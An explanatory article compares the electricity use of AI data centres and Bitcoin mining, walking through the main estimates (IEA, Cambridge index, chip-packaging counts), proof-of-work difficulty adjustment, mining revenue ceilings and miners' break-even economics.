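# AI and Cryptocurrency Mining: Comparing Their Electricity Use and What Would Remain If Either Were Abandoned

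## What do AI and mining computers do, and what could abandoning them mean?

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency mining because both use electricity for computation on an industrial scale. Proof-of-work mining secures a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. Mining computers make repeated guesses to compete for the right to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record and collect a reward. AI computers train and run models such as the ones behind chatbots.

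The persistence argument holds that if people gave up cryptocurrency mining, its electricity use would vanish because mining computers have no other use, whereas if they gave up AI, its servers would keep running for other purposes. A blog post, *When the AI boom subsides, the data centers will remain*, makes a similar argument. It predicts that today's AI companies will implode and that firms like Microsoft and Google will buy what they leave: "The applications will flounder, but the data centers will remain". The precedent is the dotcom crash, when companies failed but their infrastructure survived and was used for later web services.

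That may well be right about the buildings, but it doesn't settle the question about electricity, because a building can stand for decades without using any. The answer depends largely on who stops doing what, and on what remains.

### Power, energy and the inside of a data centre

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. For example, a laptop that runs at 0.03 kilowatts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour (GiovanH, 2024, *Is AI eating all the energy?*). Industries' electricity use is usually measured in gigawatts (GW) and terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year comes to 8.76 TWh.

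The researcher Alex de Vries, whom GiovanH quotes, did this calculation for the 100,000 AI servers that the chip company Nvidia was due to deliver in 2023. If every server were the model that draws the most power, at 10.2 kilowatts each, together they would draw 1.02 GW and use 8.9 TWh a year. That assumes they all run at full power all year. A figure in gigawatts often describes the most a site could draw, and a 10.2-kilowatt server uses no energy while it is switched off.

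A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and a data centre is a building full of them, kept in racks alongside storage and network equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the building also needs fans, chillers or liquid cooling. It also needs transformers, backup batteries, generators and a connection to the grid, which can be the slowest part to get. The second part of GiovanH's *Is AI eating all the energy?* reproduces a Bloomberg interview in which the president of the utility Dominion Energy Virginia put the wait at two to four years.

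Most of what data centres do has nothing to do with AI. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) lists email, streaming, maps, online banking and messaging among their other uses, and attributes only about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 to facilities that focus on AI. Ars Technica's *Taking a closer look at AI's supposed energy apocalypse* points out that data centres were growing fast long before chatbots. This is much of what makes the persistence argument plausible, since people would expect services such as email to continue if chatbots were abandoned.

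AI work consists of training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A training run uses far more electricity than an answer. GiovanH reproduces measurements by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell showing that training and fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B, a small language model, took about 59,000 kWh, while using it once takes 0.0001 kWh. It takes some 593 million uses to consume as much electricity as making the model did.

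Large services do handle that many uses, though, and Our World in Data judges that inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity demand. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model from the company xAI, took about 0.31 TWh. That is about 0.2% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If people stopped using AI tomorrow, inference would fall at once, but a training run already under way would continue until the developer chose to end it.

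### How proof-of-work mining works

Anyone can copy a digital coin, so a digital currency needs some way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks normally do this by keeping the accounts. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency, proposed to replace the bank with a public record that nobody can alter without redoing the computation that went into it. *Block Chain*, a chapter of the Bitcoin developers' documentation, describes the procedure:

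1. A miner gathers recent transactions into a block and writes an 80-byte summary of it, the header. The header contains a fingerprint of the previous block, which chains the two together, and a number that the miner can change at will.
2. The miner's computer puts the header through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a seemingly random number.
3. If the result is no higher than a certain target, the block is valid. If it is higher, the miner changes the header slightly and tries again. There is no way to work out a winning header in advance, so the only method is to guess.
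4. The winner publishes the block and collects the block reward, which consists of newly created coins (the subsidy, 3.125 bitcoins per block in 2026) and the fees that payers attached to their transactions. Everyone else starts on the next block.

If the target were halfway up the range of possible results, about half of all guesses would win. Bitcoin's target is far lower. The network expresses it as a "difficulty", and multiplying the difficulty by 2³² (about 4.3 billion) gives the average number of guesses needed per block (Cook, *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, 2026). On 27 November 2026 the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion (BTC Mining Markets, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*, 2026), so a block takes about 6.2 × 10²³ guesses on average. To make that many in ten minutes, miners need a combined hashrate (guesses per second) of about 10²¹.

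Why ten minutes? The protocol aims for that interval and changes the difficulty to keep to it. Every 2,016 blocks, the software on the network compares the time those blocks took with the two weeks they should have taken:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time actually taken)

A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. Blocks had been arriving every 11 minutes and 1 second, so the difficulty fell by 9.13% on 14 November 2026. Blocks then arrived every 9 minutes and 18 seconds, so it rose by 7.61% later that month.

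Because of this rule, Bitcoin needs no particular amount of electricity to keep its record going. Suppose half the machines, all of equal speed and efficiency, shut down just after an adjustment. Blocks would arrive every twenty minutes, and the next adjustment would come after four weeks instead of two. The difficulty would then halve, and the remaining machines would produce a block every ten minutes, as before, on half the electricity. Bitcoin would lose some protection, because an attacker who wants to rewrite the record has to outguess all the other machines, and there would be fewer of them. Adding machines increases both protection and electricity use, but over time it doesn't produce more blocks.

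Proof of stake, which the cryptocurrency Ethereum adopted in 2022, replaces the guessing contest with random selection. Holders lock up coins as a deposit, and the protocol picks one of them to propose the next block, with better odds for larger deposits. Holders who cheat can lose their deposits.

### One calculation, many, or almost anything

Miners once used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that also run video games, but Bitcoin miners have moved to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). Greenbaum (2026) writes in *What's The Difference Between Data Centers And Crypto Mining?* that miners rely mainly on GPUs, which is wrong for Bitcoin. An owner could sell a GPU for gaming or AI work, but a Bitcoin ASIC can only compute Bitcoin's hash function, which is SHA-256 performed twice. Its only other use is mining the few smaller currencies that share this function.

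An AI accelerator is a GPU or similar chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training a model consists largely of such calculations, and Autodesk's *Can sustainable AI practices overcome the problem of AI's power consumption?* explains that GPUs finish them faster than conventional processors by running them side by side. Weather simulation, molecular modelling and film effects involve the same kind of work. AI servers also have far more memory than mining rigs, as Greenbaum correctly notes, because their chips need a constant supply of data.

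An ordinary server has a general-purpose processor, so it can do almost any computing task, such as hosting a website, keeping a bank's ledger, or even running a small AI model slowly.

The claim that "the servers would run on for other purposes" is nearly trivial for ordinary servers, since they already have other work. It is a substantive prediction about accelerators, which would be a wasteful way to deliver email. To keep them busy, other users would need enough parallel arithmetic to fill the machines that AI had left idle.

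### Four ways to give something up

"If people gave up AI" can describe at least four events, and they have different effects on the electricity meter.

- One user stops. A person closes a chatbot account, while other customers carry on and the machines stay on. In mining it depends on who counts as a user. Someone who stops paying with bitcoin removes a payment, and the guessing goes on regardless. A miner who quits unplugs a machine.
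- All users stop. Requests to AI models fall to zero, or nobody wants the coin any more and the block reward becomes worthless. A loss of trust could do this to a currency. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reports worries among prominent figures in crypto and cybersecurity that AI-fuelled discoveries could undermine the encryption tools behind digital currencies.
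- Operators switch machines off. Electricity is an avoidable cost, meaning that the owner escapes it by flipping the switch. The price of the machine is not, because the owner has already paid it. It can therefore make sense to keep running a machine that will never earn back its price, so long as it earns more than it costs to run. When the coin's price sinks too low even for that, miners shut down, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) warned in November that continued weak prices could bring more shutdowns.
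- Nobody replaces the machines when they wear out. Electricity use then declines over years. De Vries spread the cost of AI servers over three years in a calculation that GiovanH quotes, but that is an accounting period, and a machine can work for longer if its owner sees a reason to keep it.

The persistence argument tends to compare two different kinds of abandonment, with operators shutting down mining machines but customers leaving AI services. If operators shut down both, much of the contrast disappears, because an AI accelerator that is turned off draws as little power as a mining machine that is turned off. The remaining contrast is in the owners' motives to keep the machines running. A mining machine has almost no other paying use, but an AI server might.

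### What can stay behind

"Remain" can also mean several things. The electricity use, the chips, the building with its grid connection, or the debts might persist, and any one of these can outlast the others.

Machines use electricity only while they are on, but some are left on through neglect. *When the AI boom subsides, the data centers will remain* says that 13% of data-centre workloads are "zombie processes", left running by owners who have moved on to something else. The chips last until they fail, though newer, more efficient ones may make them not worth running well before then. A company that borrowed to build a data centre owes the money whether or not the machines run, so it has a reason to look for new tenants but no reason to keep unused machines running.

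The building and its grid connection probably last longest, and in this respect mining is much more like AI than the persistence argument implies. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the mining companies Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed multi-billion-dollar AI data-centre agreements, as miners redirect their power capacity from Bitcoin to AI. The ASICs are useless for AI work, but the right to draw many megawatts from the grid is still useful, so a site can go on using electricity after mining there ends.

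### Baseline, marginal and average electricity

Three terms help describe how much electricity a given use accounts for. Baseline electricity is what equipment and buildings draw whether or not that use takes place. Marginal electricity is the amount that one more unit of use adds or one fewer saves. Average electricity is the total divided by the number of units of use, so it includes a share of the baseline for each unit.

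The last two can differ enormously. GiovanH works through the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that took roughly 50,000 kWh to train and takes about 0.003 kWh to produce a picture. Averaged over *x* pictures, with training included, each one costs

50,000 ÷ *x* + 0.003 kWh

Including training, the average electricity use per picture is 1 kWh after about 50,000 pictures and 0.00305 kWh after a billion. Each additional picture uses 0.003 kWh, regardless of how many have been made. A person who decided against making one would have saved at most that much, because the training electricity had already been used.

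The gap is even wider for mining. In 2024 GiovanH put a single Bitcoin transaction at 488.90 kWh, an average found by dividing the network's electricity use by its number of payments. Making one fewer payment would have saved almost no electricity, because miners hash an 80-byte header whether the block is full or nearly empty. Higher fees might lead miners to run more machines, but fees added only 0.61% to the subsidy in the second half of November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets.

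## How much electricity do AI and mining use?

AI and Bitcoin mining each used roughly half a percent of the world's electricity in 2025. The main figures for AI come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts total data centre consumption at 485 TWh for the year. Our World in Data splits that total into 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for the rest. Neither figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

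Preliminary research from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that the Bitcoin network was using about 190 TWh of electricity a year in December 2025, up from 138 TWh in June 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

Comparing 190 TWh for Bitcoin with 155 TWh for AI slightly understates AI's relative use, because the two figures cover different periods. The Bitcoin figure is the rate at which miners were using electricity in December (about 21.7 GW), extended over a year. The AI figure is what AI-focused data centres used over the whole of 2025. If Bitcoin's consumption rose steadily between Cambridge's two dates, miners used roughly 175 TWh in 2025, still somewhat more than the AI-focused centres. But the IEA reports that the AI-focused centres' consumption grew by 50% that year. If that growth was smooth, their consumption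 reached an annualised rate of about 190 TWh by December, the same as Bitcoin's.

All of these numbers are estimates, and the uncertainty in each is larger than the gap between them.

### Estimating Bitcoin's electricity from its hashrate

Nobody meters the Bitcoin network's total electricity use. Researchers can estimate its hashrate, the number of guesses its machines make per second, because the difficulty and timing of blocks are public. But they don't know which machines make the guesses, and an old machine can need several times as much electricity per guess as a new one.

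The Cambridge centre runs a daily index that fills this gap with assumptions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. Take the network's average hashrate for the day.
2. List the available mining machines with their efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), a terahash being a trillion guesses. A 1,000-watt machine that makes 10 trillion guesses a second uses 100 J/TH, and lower is better. For recent years the index counts only machines from Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, which together have at least 85% of the market.
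3. Drop every machine that would lose money. The model assumes that miners pay an average of 5 cents per kWh and run a machine only if it earns at least what its electricity costs. The cut-off in J/TH is the day's mining revenue ÷ (terahashes computed that day × price of a joule). The centre smooths this over 14 days, since miners don't react to every dip.
4. Average the efficiency of the machines that are left, giving newer models more weight. A model starts with full weight two months after its release, to allow for delivery, and its weight falls in steps to zero after five years.
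5. Multiply the hashrate by that average, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads.

Written out, the last step is

power = hashrate × average efficiency × 1.10

The difficulty in late November 2026 implied a hashrate of about 1.04 billion terahashes per second. If the average machine used 20 J/TH (a round number chosen for illustration), the machines would draw 20.8 GW, and the network would use about 200 TWh a year with overheads. At that hashrate, raising the assumed average by 1 J/TH adds 10 TWh to the yearly total. Most of the uncertainty about Bitcoin's electricity use therefore comes from uncertainty about the average machine's efficiency.

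Simon Fraser University's *Which uses more electricity, AI or crypto?* (2025) recorded the centre's best guess for 30 July 2025 as 187 TWh, with bounds of about 95 and 419 TWh.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculates these bounds from two extreme cases, so they are not error bars in the usual sense. For the lower bound, it assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, with overheads of 1%. For the upper bound, it assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still earns enough to cover its electricity bill, with overheads of 20%. Excluding overheads, the least efficient of these machines needed about 3.7 times as much electricity per guess as the most efficient. The centre calls both bounds "purely hypothetical". Real miners own a mixture of machines, so the true figure is unlikely to be close to either bound.

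The best guess has its own problems. Miners who pay 3 cents per kWh can run older machines than the model assumes, while those who pay 8 cents have to retire theirs sooner. Some miners run their machines faster or slower than the manufacturer intended. The model also ignores maintenance costs, which would lead miners to retire some old machines earlier.

The Cambridge index has needed correcting before. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, announced its first major revision after evidence that it had periodically overestimated the network's use. The earlier version gave too much weight to ageing machines, especially in 2021, when mining was so profitable that almost any machine could run at a profit. Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* reports that the estimate for 2021 fell from 104 to 89 TWh.

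Other researchers have reached quite different estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists two from 2018, 105 TWh by McCook and 30.1 TWh by Krause and Tolaymat. Two from early 2022 were closer together, at 89 TWh from the investment firm CoinShares and 117.3 TWh from de Vries and three co-authors. An error of 20 or 30% in the current figure wouldn't be surprising.

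The 138 and 190 TWh figures come from a separate project at the same centre, which surveys mining companies. According to the University of Cambridge, the firms behind the 138 TWh estimate represented 48% of global mining. The newer survey covered a little more than half of the hashrate, according to The Energy Mag. Companies chose whether to answer, and American ones were probably overrepresented in the first round. The index's 187 TWh in July 2025 fits reasonably well with the survey-based figures on either side of it, which offers some reassurance but is not an independent check.

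### Estimating AI's electricity from chip production

Chip makers publish how much power many of their AI chips draw, but data-centre operators rarely disclose how many chips they run or how hard they run them. Google's researchers reported that machine learning accounted for 10–15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021. Google has since stopped publishing the split and has described it as "not meaningful".

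Alex de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, got around this by counting chips at a bottleneck in their manufacture. De Vries-Gao, who also made the Nvidia server calculation under the name Alex de Vries, founded Digiconomist, which publishes a rival estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use. Nearly all advanced AI accelerators need a process called CoWoS, which packages a processor together with fast memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging, and it couldn't keep up with demand in 2023 and 2024. The number of silicon discs, or wafers, used in the process therefore limits how many accelerators companies could have made.

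Analysts estimated TSMC's capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They attributed 44% of it to Nvidia in 2023 and 48% in 2024, and 8% and 10% to its competitor AMD. De Vries-Gao used the size of each chip package to calculate how many accelerators one wafer could yield.

| Accelerators | Year | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips made | Maximum power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
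| Nvidia Ampere | 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 0.77 million | 400 W |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 0.80 million | 700 W |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3.34 million | 700 W |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 0.30 million | 700–1,000 W |
| AMD MI200 | 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 0.17 million | 500 W |
| AMD MI300 | 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 0.39 million | 750 W |

That comes to about 5.8 million chips with a combined maximum of 3.8 GW. Blackwell's yield is the least certain. De Vries-Gao used half of Morgan Stanley analysts' estimate, but there were so few Blackwell chips that the yield hardly affects the total.

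Getting from chips to data-centre electricity takes a few more assumptions:

- A complete AI server draws at least 79% more than its accelerators alone, because it also has ordinary processors, memory and fans. This raises 3.8 GW to 6.8 GW.
- Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of TSMC's capacity over the two years. Much of the rest went into custom chips such as Google's, whose specifications are secret. If those need as much power per wafer, the total is 12.0 GW.
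- The servers run at 65% of their maximum on average, and the building adds 20% for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying by 0.65 and 1.2 gives 5.3 GW for Nvidia and AMD, or 9.4 GW for everyone.

Over a year, this is 46 to 82 TWh. The low end includes only Nvidia and AMD, so if the other assumptions are right, the answer should be near the top of the range. But those assumptions are uncertain. Varying the servers' utilisation between 55 and 75% and the overheads between 10 and 30% would change the high estimate of 9.4 GW to between 7.3 and 11.7 GW.

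The calculation also excludes chips made after 2024. TSMC planned to double its capacity again in 2025, and de Vries-Gao projected that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of that year, more than Bitcoin mining. A constant draw of 23 GW would use about 201 TWh in a year.

The IEA's later figure of 155 TWh is nearly double the top of the 46–82 TWh range, but that range excludes everything built in 2025. If demand rose evenly from 9.4 GW at the start of the year to 23 GW at the end, it would have averaged 16.2 GW, or 142 TWh over the year, which is within 10% of the IEA's figure.

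The match is partly luck. The IEA's 50% growth rate implies that AI-focused centres used about 103 TWh in 2024, whereas the chips in de Vries-Gao's calculation would have used 82 TWh even if all of them had run for the full year. The IEA's estimate therefore starts higher and grows more slowly. One likely reason is that it includes the older chips and other equipment in AI-focused data centres, while de Vries-Gao counts recent accelerators wherever they are. Companies also need time to install chips after TSMC has packaged them, so some of the chips behind the 23 GW may not have been switched on until 2026.

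Still, a calculation based on silicon wafers and the IEA's estimate both put AI's electricity consumption in 2025 between 100 and 200 TWh. Their agreement is decent evidence for the order of magnitude, but the range is too wide to show whether AI or Bitcoin used more if the difference was only 20 TWh.

### The ranking depends on what counts

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, using data from the analysis firm S&P Global, gives 788 TWh for data centres in 2025, over 300 TWh more than the IEA's figure. Our World in Data explains that the larger total includes cryptocurrency mining, and estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh. Adding Bitcoin's electricity use to the Energy Institute's total would therefore count it twice.

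Without mining, the estimates still differ by 103 to 153 TWh, which could be as much as the IEA attributes to all AI-focused centres. The gap probably comes from the methods. S&P starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it operators use, while the IEA tries to estimate more directly how much electricity the computers and cooling use. Neither explains its method fully enough for an outsider to find the exact cause. The Energy Institute notes that its data covers 47 countries and excludes server rooms and other small sites. These limits should make its total lower, so the real gap may be wider.

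The IEA's 155 TWh covers only AI-focused data centres, where most large models run. It leaves out AI run in ordinary data centres, and Our World in Data warns that the distinction is "not always clean-cut". If AI used 6% of the electricity in those other data centres, its total for 2025 would be about 175 TWh, as much as Bitcoin. Machine learning's share at Google was 10–15% even before the chatbot boom, which suggests that 6% is plausible.

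Comparing Bitcoin mining with all data centres is the opposite mistake, because about two-thirds of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 went to those that don't focus on AI. The comparison makes AI's electricity use look nearly three times as large as Bitcoin mining's. It also makes the persistence argument look stronger than it is, because the other data centres would have plenty of work without AI.

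### Has Bitcoin's consumption "barely moved"?

In *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, a September 2026 article on the South African site TechCentral, Van Rooyen (2026) puts Bitcoin's electricity use at about 138 TWh a year. He writes that this figure has "barely moved in years" and that AI "has already drawn level".

The first part is wrong. The 138 TWh is Cambridge's estimate for June 2024, so it was more than two years old when the article appeared. Cambridge's estimate for December 2025 was 190 TWh, 38% higher. The estimates also rose in earlier years. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Cost of Sound Money* reported 53 TWh when Cambridge launched its index in 2019, and the revised figure for 2021 is 89 TWh. Cambridge changed its methods along the way, but that moved the 2021 figure by 15 TWh and can't account for a total rise of more than 130 TWh.

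Bitcoin's hashrate fell in 2026, so its electricity consumption, which had been climbing, has probably dropped below its December level. Because consumption changes so much, any single figure for Bitcoin goes out of date quickly.

Van Rooyen's claim about AI is better supported. AI and mining were using about the same amount of electricity by the end of 2025, and AI probably uses more now. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by roughly 25% a year. At that rate, they would use a little over 190 TWh in 2026. If they repeated 2025's growth of 50%, they would use more than 230 TWh.

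The IEA reports shortages of advanced chips, memory, grid connections and gas turbines, and considers the most aggressive near-term growth scenarios less likely as a result. The article's claim that "nothing caps" where AI goes next is therefore too strong, at least for the next few years.

### What forecasters expected, and what they expect now

In early 2024 the IEA published a forecast of the combined electricity use of data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies. The news site techyes reports that the three used 460 TWh in 2022, including 110 TWh for crypto mining, and could use as much as 1,050 TWh by 2026.

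The top of that range, 1,050 TWh, now looks far too high. Data centres and Bitcoin together used about 660 TWh in 2025. If data centres' electricity use grew by another 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, and mining stayed at its December 2025 level, the total would be about 760 TWh. People who repeated 1,050 TWh as AI's coming demand were wrong because the figure was an upper limit on what could happen, not a prediction, and because it included mining.

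Combining the three also hid which one was growing. According to figures from the time, data centres used 350 TWh in 2022, excluding mining, and their use had grown by 39% by 2025. Mining's use rose by 73%, from 110 TWh to an annualised 190 TWh, even though the earlier figure covers all mined currencies and the later one only Bitcoin. Data centres added more terawatt-hours, but mining grew faster in percentage terms while public attention was moving from Bitcoin to AI.

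The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data divides a total of 945 TWh into 465 TWh for AI-focused centres and 480 TWh for the rest. In an S&P Global scenario, data centres use 1,550 TWh in the same year.

Most of the 600 TWh difference comes from the forecasters' very different starting points in 2025, since they expect almost identical proportional growth. The IEA's projection is 1.96 times its own figure for that year, and S&P's scenario is 1.97 times the 788 TWh that the Energy Institute took from S&P.

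The IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection if manufacturers clear the bottlenecks and power-hungry uses such as AI agents become popular. It also warns that growth is sensitive to investors' confidence, because technology companies can no longer pay for all the new data centres themselves.

### The estimates side by side

| Value | Year | Boundary | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|
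| 485 TWh | 2025 | All data centres, without mining | Estimated use of computers, cooling and other infrastructure (IEA) |
| 155 TWh | 2025 | AI-focused data centres | Part of the IEA total (Our World in Data) |
| 330 TWh | 2025 | All other data centres | Part of the IEA total (Our World in Data) |
| 788 TWh | 2025 | Data centres in 47 countries, with mining but without small server rooms | Installed capacity and assumed use (Energy Institute) |
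| 46–82 TWh | 2025 | AI systems with chips made in 2023 and 2024; the low end covers only Nvidia and AMD | Chip-packaging capacity (de Vries-Gao) |
| 23 GW, or 201 TWh annualised | End of 2025, projected | AI systems with chips made from 2023 to 2025 | Same method, with packaging capacity doubling (de Vries-Gao) |
| 138 TWh, annualised | June 2024 | Bitcoin | Survey covering 48% of mining (University of Cambridge) |
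| 187 TWh, annualised (bounds 95 and 419) | 30 July 2025 | Bitcoin | Hashrate and assumed machine efficiency (Cambridge index, in Simon Fraser University) |
| 190 TWh, annualised | December 2025 | Bitcoin | Preliminary; survey covering just over half of hashrate (The Energy Mag) |
| 460 TWh | 2022 | Data centres, AI and all cryptocurrencies | IEA estimate from early 2024 (techyes) |
| Up to 1,050 TWh | 2026, forecast | Data centres, AI and all cryptocurrencies | Top of the IEA's range in early 2024 (techyes) |
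| 950 TWh | 2030, projected | All data centres, without mining | Central projection (IEA) |
| 1,550 TWh | 2030, scenario | Data centres | "Power sector perspective" scenario (S&P Global) |

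## What determines how much electricity mining uses?

How many machines Bitcoin miners run and how much electricity they use depend mostly on money, since Bitcoin's rules fix neither. Miners add machines as long as they expect each one to earn more than it costs. But the network creates the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, so every new machine leaves less for the rest, and at some point adding another is no longer profitable.

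*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) expresses what miners earn as

revenue per unit of hashrate = price × (new coins + fees per block) ÷ total hashrate

Miners whose costs are below that figure run their machines, and everyone else stays out. Costs differ between miners in this model, so one with cheap electricity can make a good profit while the last one to join just breaks even. If the price of bitcoin rises, mining becomes profitable for people with higher costs, and the hashrate grows until the last entrant breaks even again.

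### The revenue ceiling

Over a year, all miners together earn

blocks per year × (new coins + fees per block) × price

Miners add one block every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, and receive 3.125 new bitcoins for each. At an example price of $56,000, a year's new bitcoins are worth about $9.2 billion. Fees would add less than 1%. Kılıç and Akar (2026) found in *Capital Costs Protect the Network* that fees averaged 0.0211 bitcoins per block between July and October 2026.

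Miners can't keep spending more on electricity than they earn, so dividing their revenue by the price of electricity gives the most they can use. At 5 cents per kWh, the average price the Cambridge index assumes, $9.2 billion in revenue buys about 184 TWh.

Actual use should be lower, because miners also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin’s Chart Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Electricity at 46%* reports that Buterin shared a table in October 2026 in which electricity makes up 46% of the cost of mining a bitcoin. If that share is right and miners break even, $9.2 billion supports about 85 TWh. Kılıç and Akar put the share nearer 60%, which would raise the estimate to 110 TWh.

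| New coins per block | Price of a bitcoin | Yearly revenue | Ceiling at 5 cents per kWh | Use if electricity is 46% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125 | $41,399 | $6.8 billion | 136 TWh | 63 TWh |
| 3.125 | $56,000 | $9.2 billion | 184 TWh | 85 TWh |
| 3.125 | $100,000 | $16.4 billion | 329 TWh | 151 TWh |
| 1.5625 (from 2028) | $56,000 | $4.6 billion | 92 TWh | 42 TWh |
| 1.5625 (from 2028) | $100,000 | $8.2 billion | 164 TWh | 76 TWh |

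The first row uses the market price on 5 December 2026, from The Star's *Bitcoin down 13.8% at $41,399* (2026).

The price of electricity matters as much as the price of bitcoin. *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners* (2021) shows that miners' maximum energy consumption is inversely proportional to the price of electricity. With bitcoin at $56,000, the maximum would be 307 TWh if miners paid 3 cents per kWh and 115 TWh if they paid 8 cents.

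The efficiency of the machines doesn't appear in the formula. If a manufacturer releases a machine that makes twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour, the first miners to buy it gain an advantage. Once everyone has it, the network can make twice as many guesses on the same electricity, the difficulty doubles, and the advantage disappears. Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* that better hardware can't reduce mining's electricity use in the long term. The exception would be hardware so expensive that miners had less money left for electricity.

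GiovanH calls mining revenue a "hard ceiling" on Bitcoin's energy use and expects the value of AI to eventually limit AI's energy use in the same way. But GiovanH thinks competition between AI companies has suspended that limit for now, since they are spending in the hope of revenue that may never arrive. Miners have much less room to spend this way, because the network pays them every ten minutes and anyone can look up how much.

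### Halvings

Every 210,000 blocks, or roughly four years, the number of new coins per block halves. It started at 50 and has been 3.125 since April 2024. The next halving is due in 2028 and, unless something else changes, will halve the ceiling too. To offset this, the price of bitcoin would have to double, or grow by about 19% a year for four years.

Price rises have roughly offset the last two halvings. In early 2020, when a block brought 12.5 new coins and a bitcoin cost just under $10,000, Sedlmeir and colleagues put the upper limit on mining's electricity use at about 120 TWh a year. The number of new coins per block has since fallen by three-quarters and the price has roughly quadrupled, so the upper limit at the price of early December 2026 is 136 TWh a year.

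As the subsidy shrinks towards zero, fees will have to replace it for miners to keep spending as much. There isn't much sign of that yet. Kılıç and Akar report that fees fell from about 0.28 to 0.02 bitcoins per block over the past decade, though they rose in dollars because the price of a bitcoin went from about $400 to $72,000. If miners earned only 2026's fees, with bitcoin at $56,000, the ceiling on their electricity use would be about 1.2 TWh.

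### When miners switch off

The revenue ceiling describes what miners can afford in the long run. On any given day, the owner of a machine has a simpler decision to make. The machine is worth running if

revenue per day > electricity used per day × price of electricity

Miners usually measure revenue by the "hashprice", the number of dollars a day they earn for each petahash per second (PH/s), which is a quadrillion guesses a second. A set of machines that makes that many guesses at 20 J/TH draws 20 kilowatts. The highest electricity price at which a machine can cover its bill is therefore

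break-even price per kWh = hashprice ÷ (24 × efficiency in J/TH)

On 6 December 2026 the hashprice was $19.04, a record low. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, works out what that meant for two machines made by Bitmain:

| | Antminer S21 XP (newer) | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 13.5 J/TH | 23 J/TH |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
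| Electricity per day at 5 cents per kWh | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Break-even electricity price | 5.9 cents | 3.5 cents |

The owner of the older machine saves about a dollar a day by switching it off, unless their electricity costs less than 3.5 cents. These figures leave out cooling, repairs and mining-pool fees, so the real break-even prices are a little lower.

They also leave out what the machine cost, because switching it off doesn't bring that money back. Kılıç and Akar quote a price of $25.70 per terahash per second for the S21 XP, or about $6,900 per machine. At 77 cents a day, it would take 25 years to earn that back, so nobody would buy one on those terms, but someone who already owns one is still 77 cents a day better off running it. When the hashprice averaged $35.80 between July and October, the same machine made about $5.30 a day and would have paid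 for itself in three and a half years.

Electricity use lags behind the price of bitcoin. When the price falls, miners stop ordering machines long before they switch off the efficient ones they have. When the price rises, they restart old machines quickly, but new ones take time to arrive and need a site with enough power.

The lag can push electricity use above the ceiling for a while. Kılıç and Akar estimate that in the summer and early autumn of 2026 the electricity for one PH/s, including cooling, cost $21 to $22 a day at 5 cents per kWh. In December miners earned only $19.04 a day per PH/s. Unless they had cheaper electricity or had already switched off their worst machines, they were losing money on electricity alone. Belov reports an estimate that the next adjustment would lower the difficulty by 6.59%, so some miners had probably switched off machines.

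Each shutdown makes mining more profitable for the remaining miners once the difficulty adjusts. At 5 cents per kWh, the S19K Pro covers its electricity costs at a hashprice of $27.60. If the price of bitcoin stayed the same, about 31% of the hashrate would have to leave to raise the hashprice from $19.04 to that level. A fall in bitcoin's price therefore drives out only the miners with the highest costs, as long as bitcoin is still worth something.

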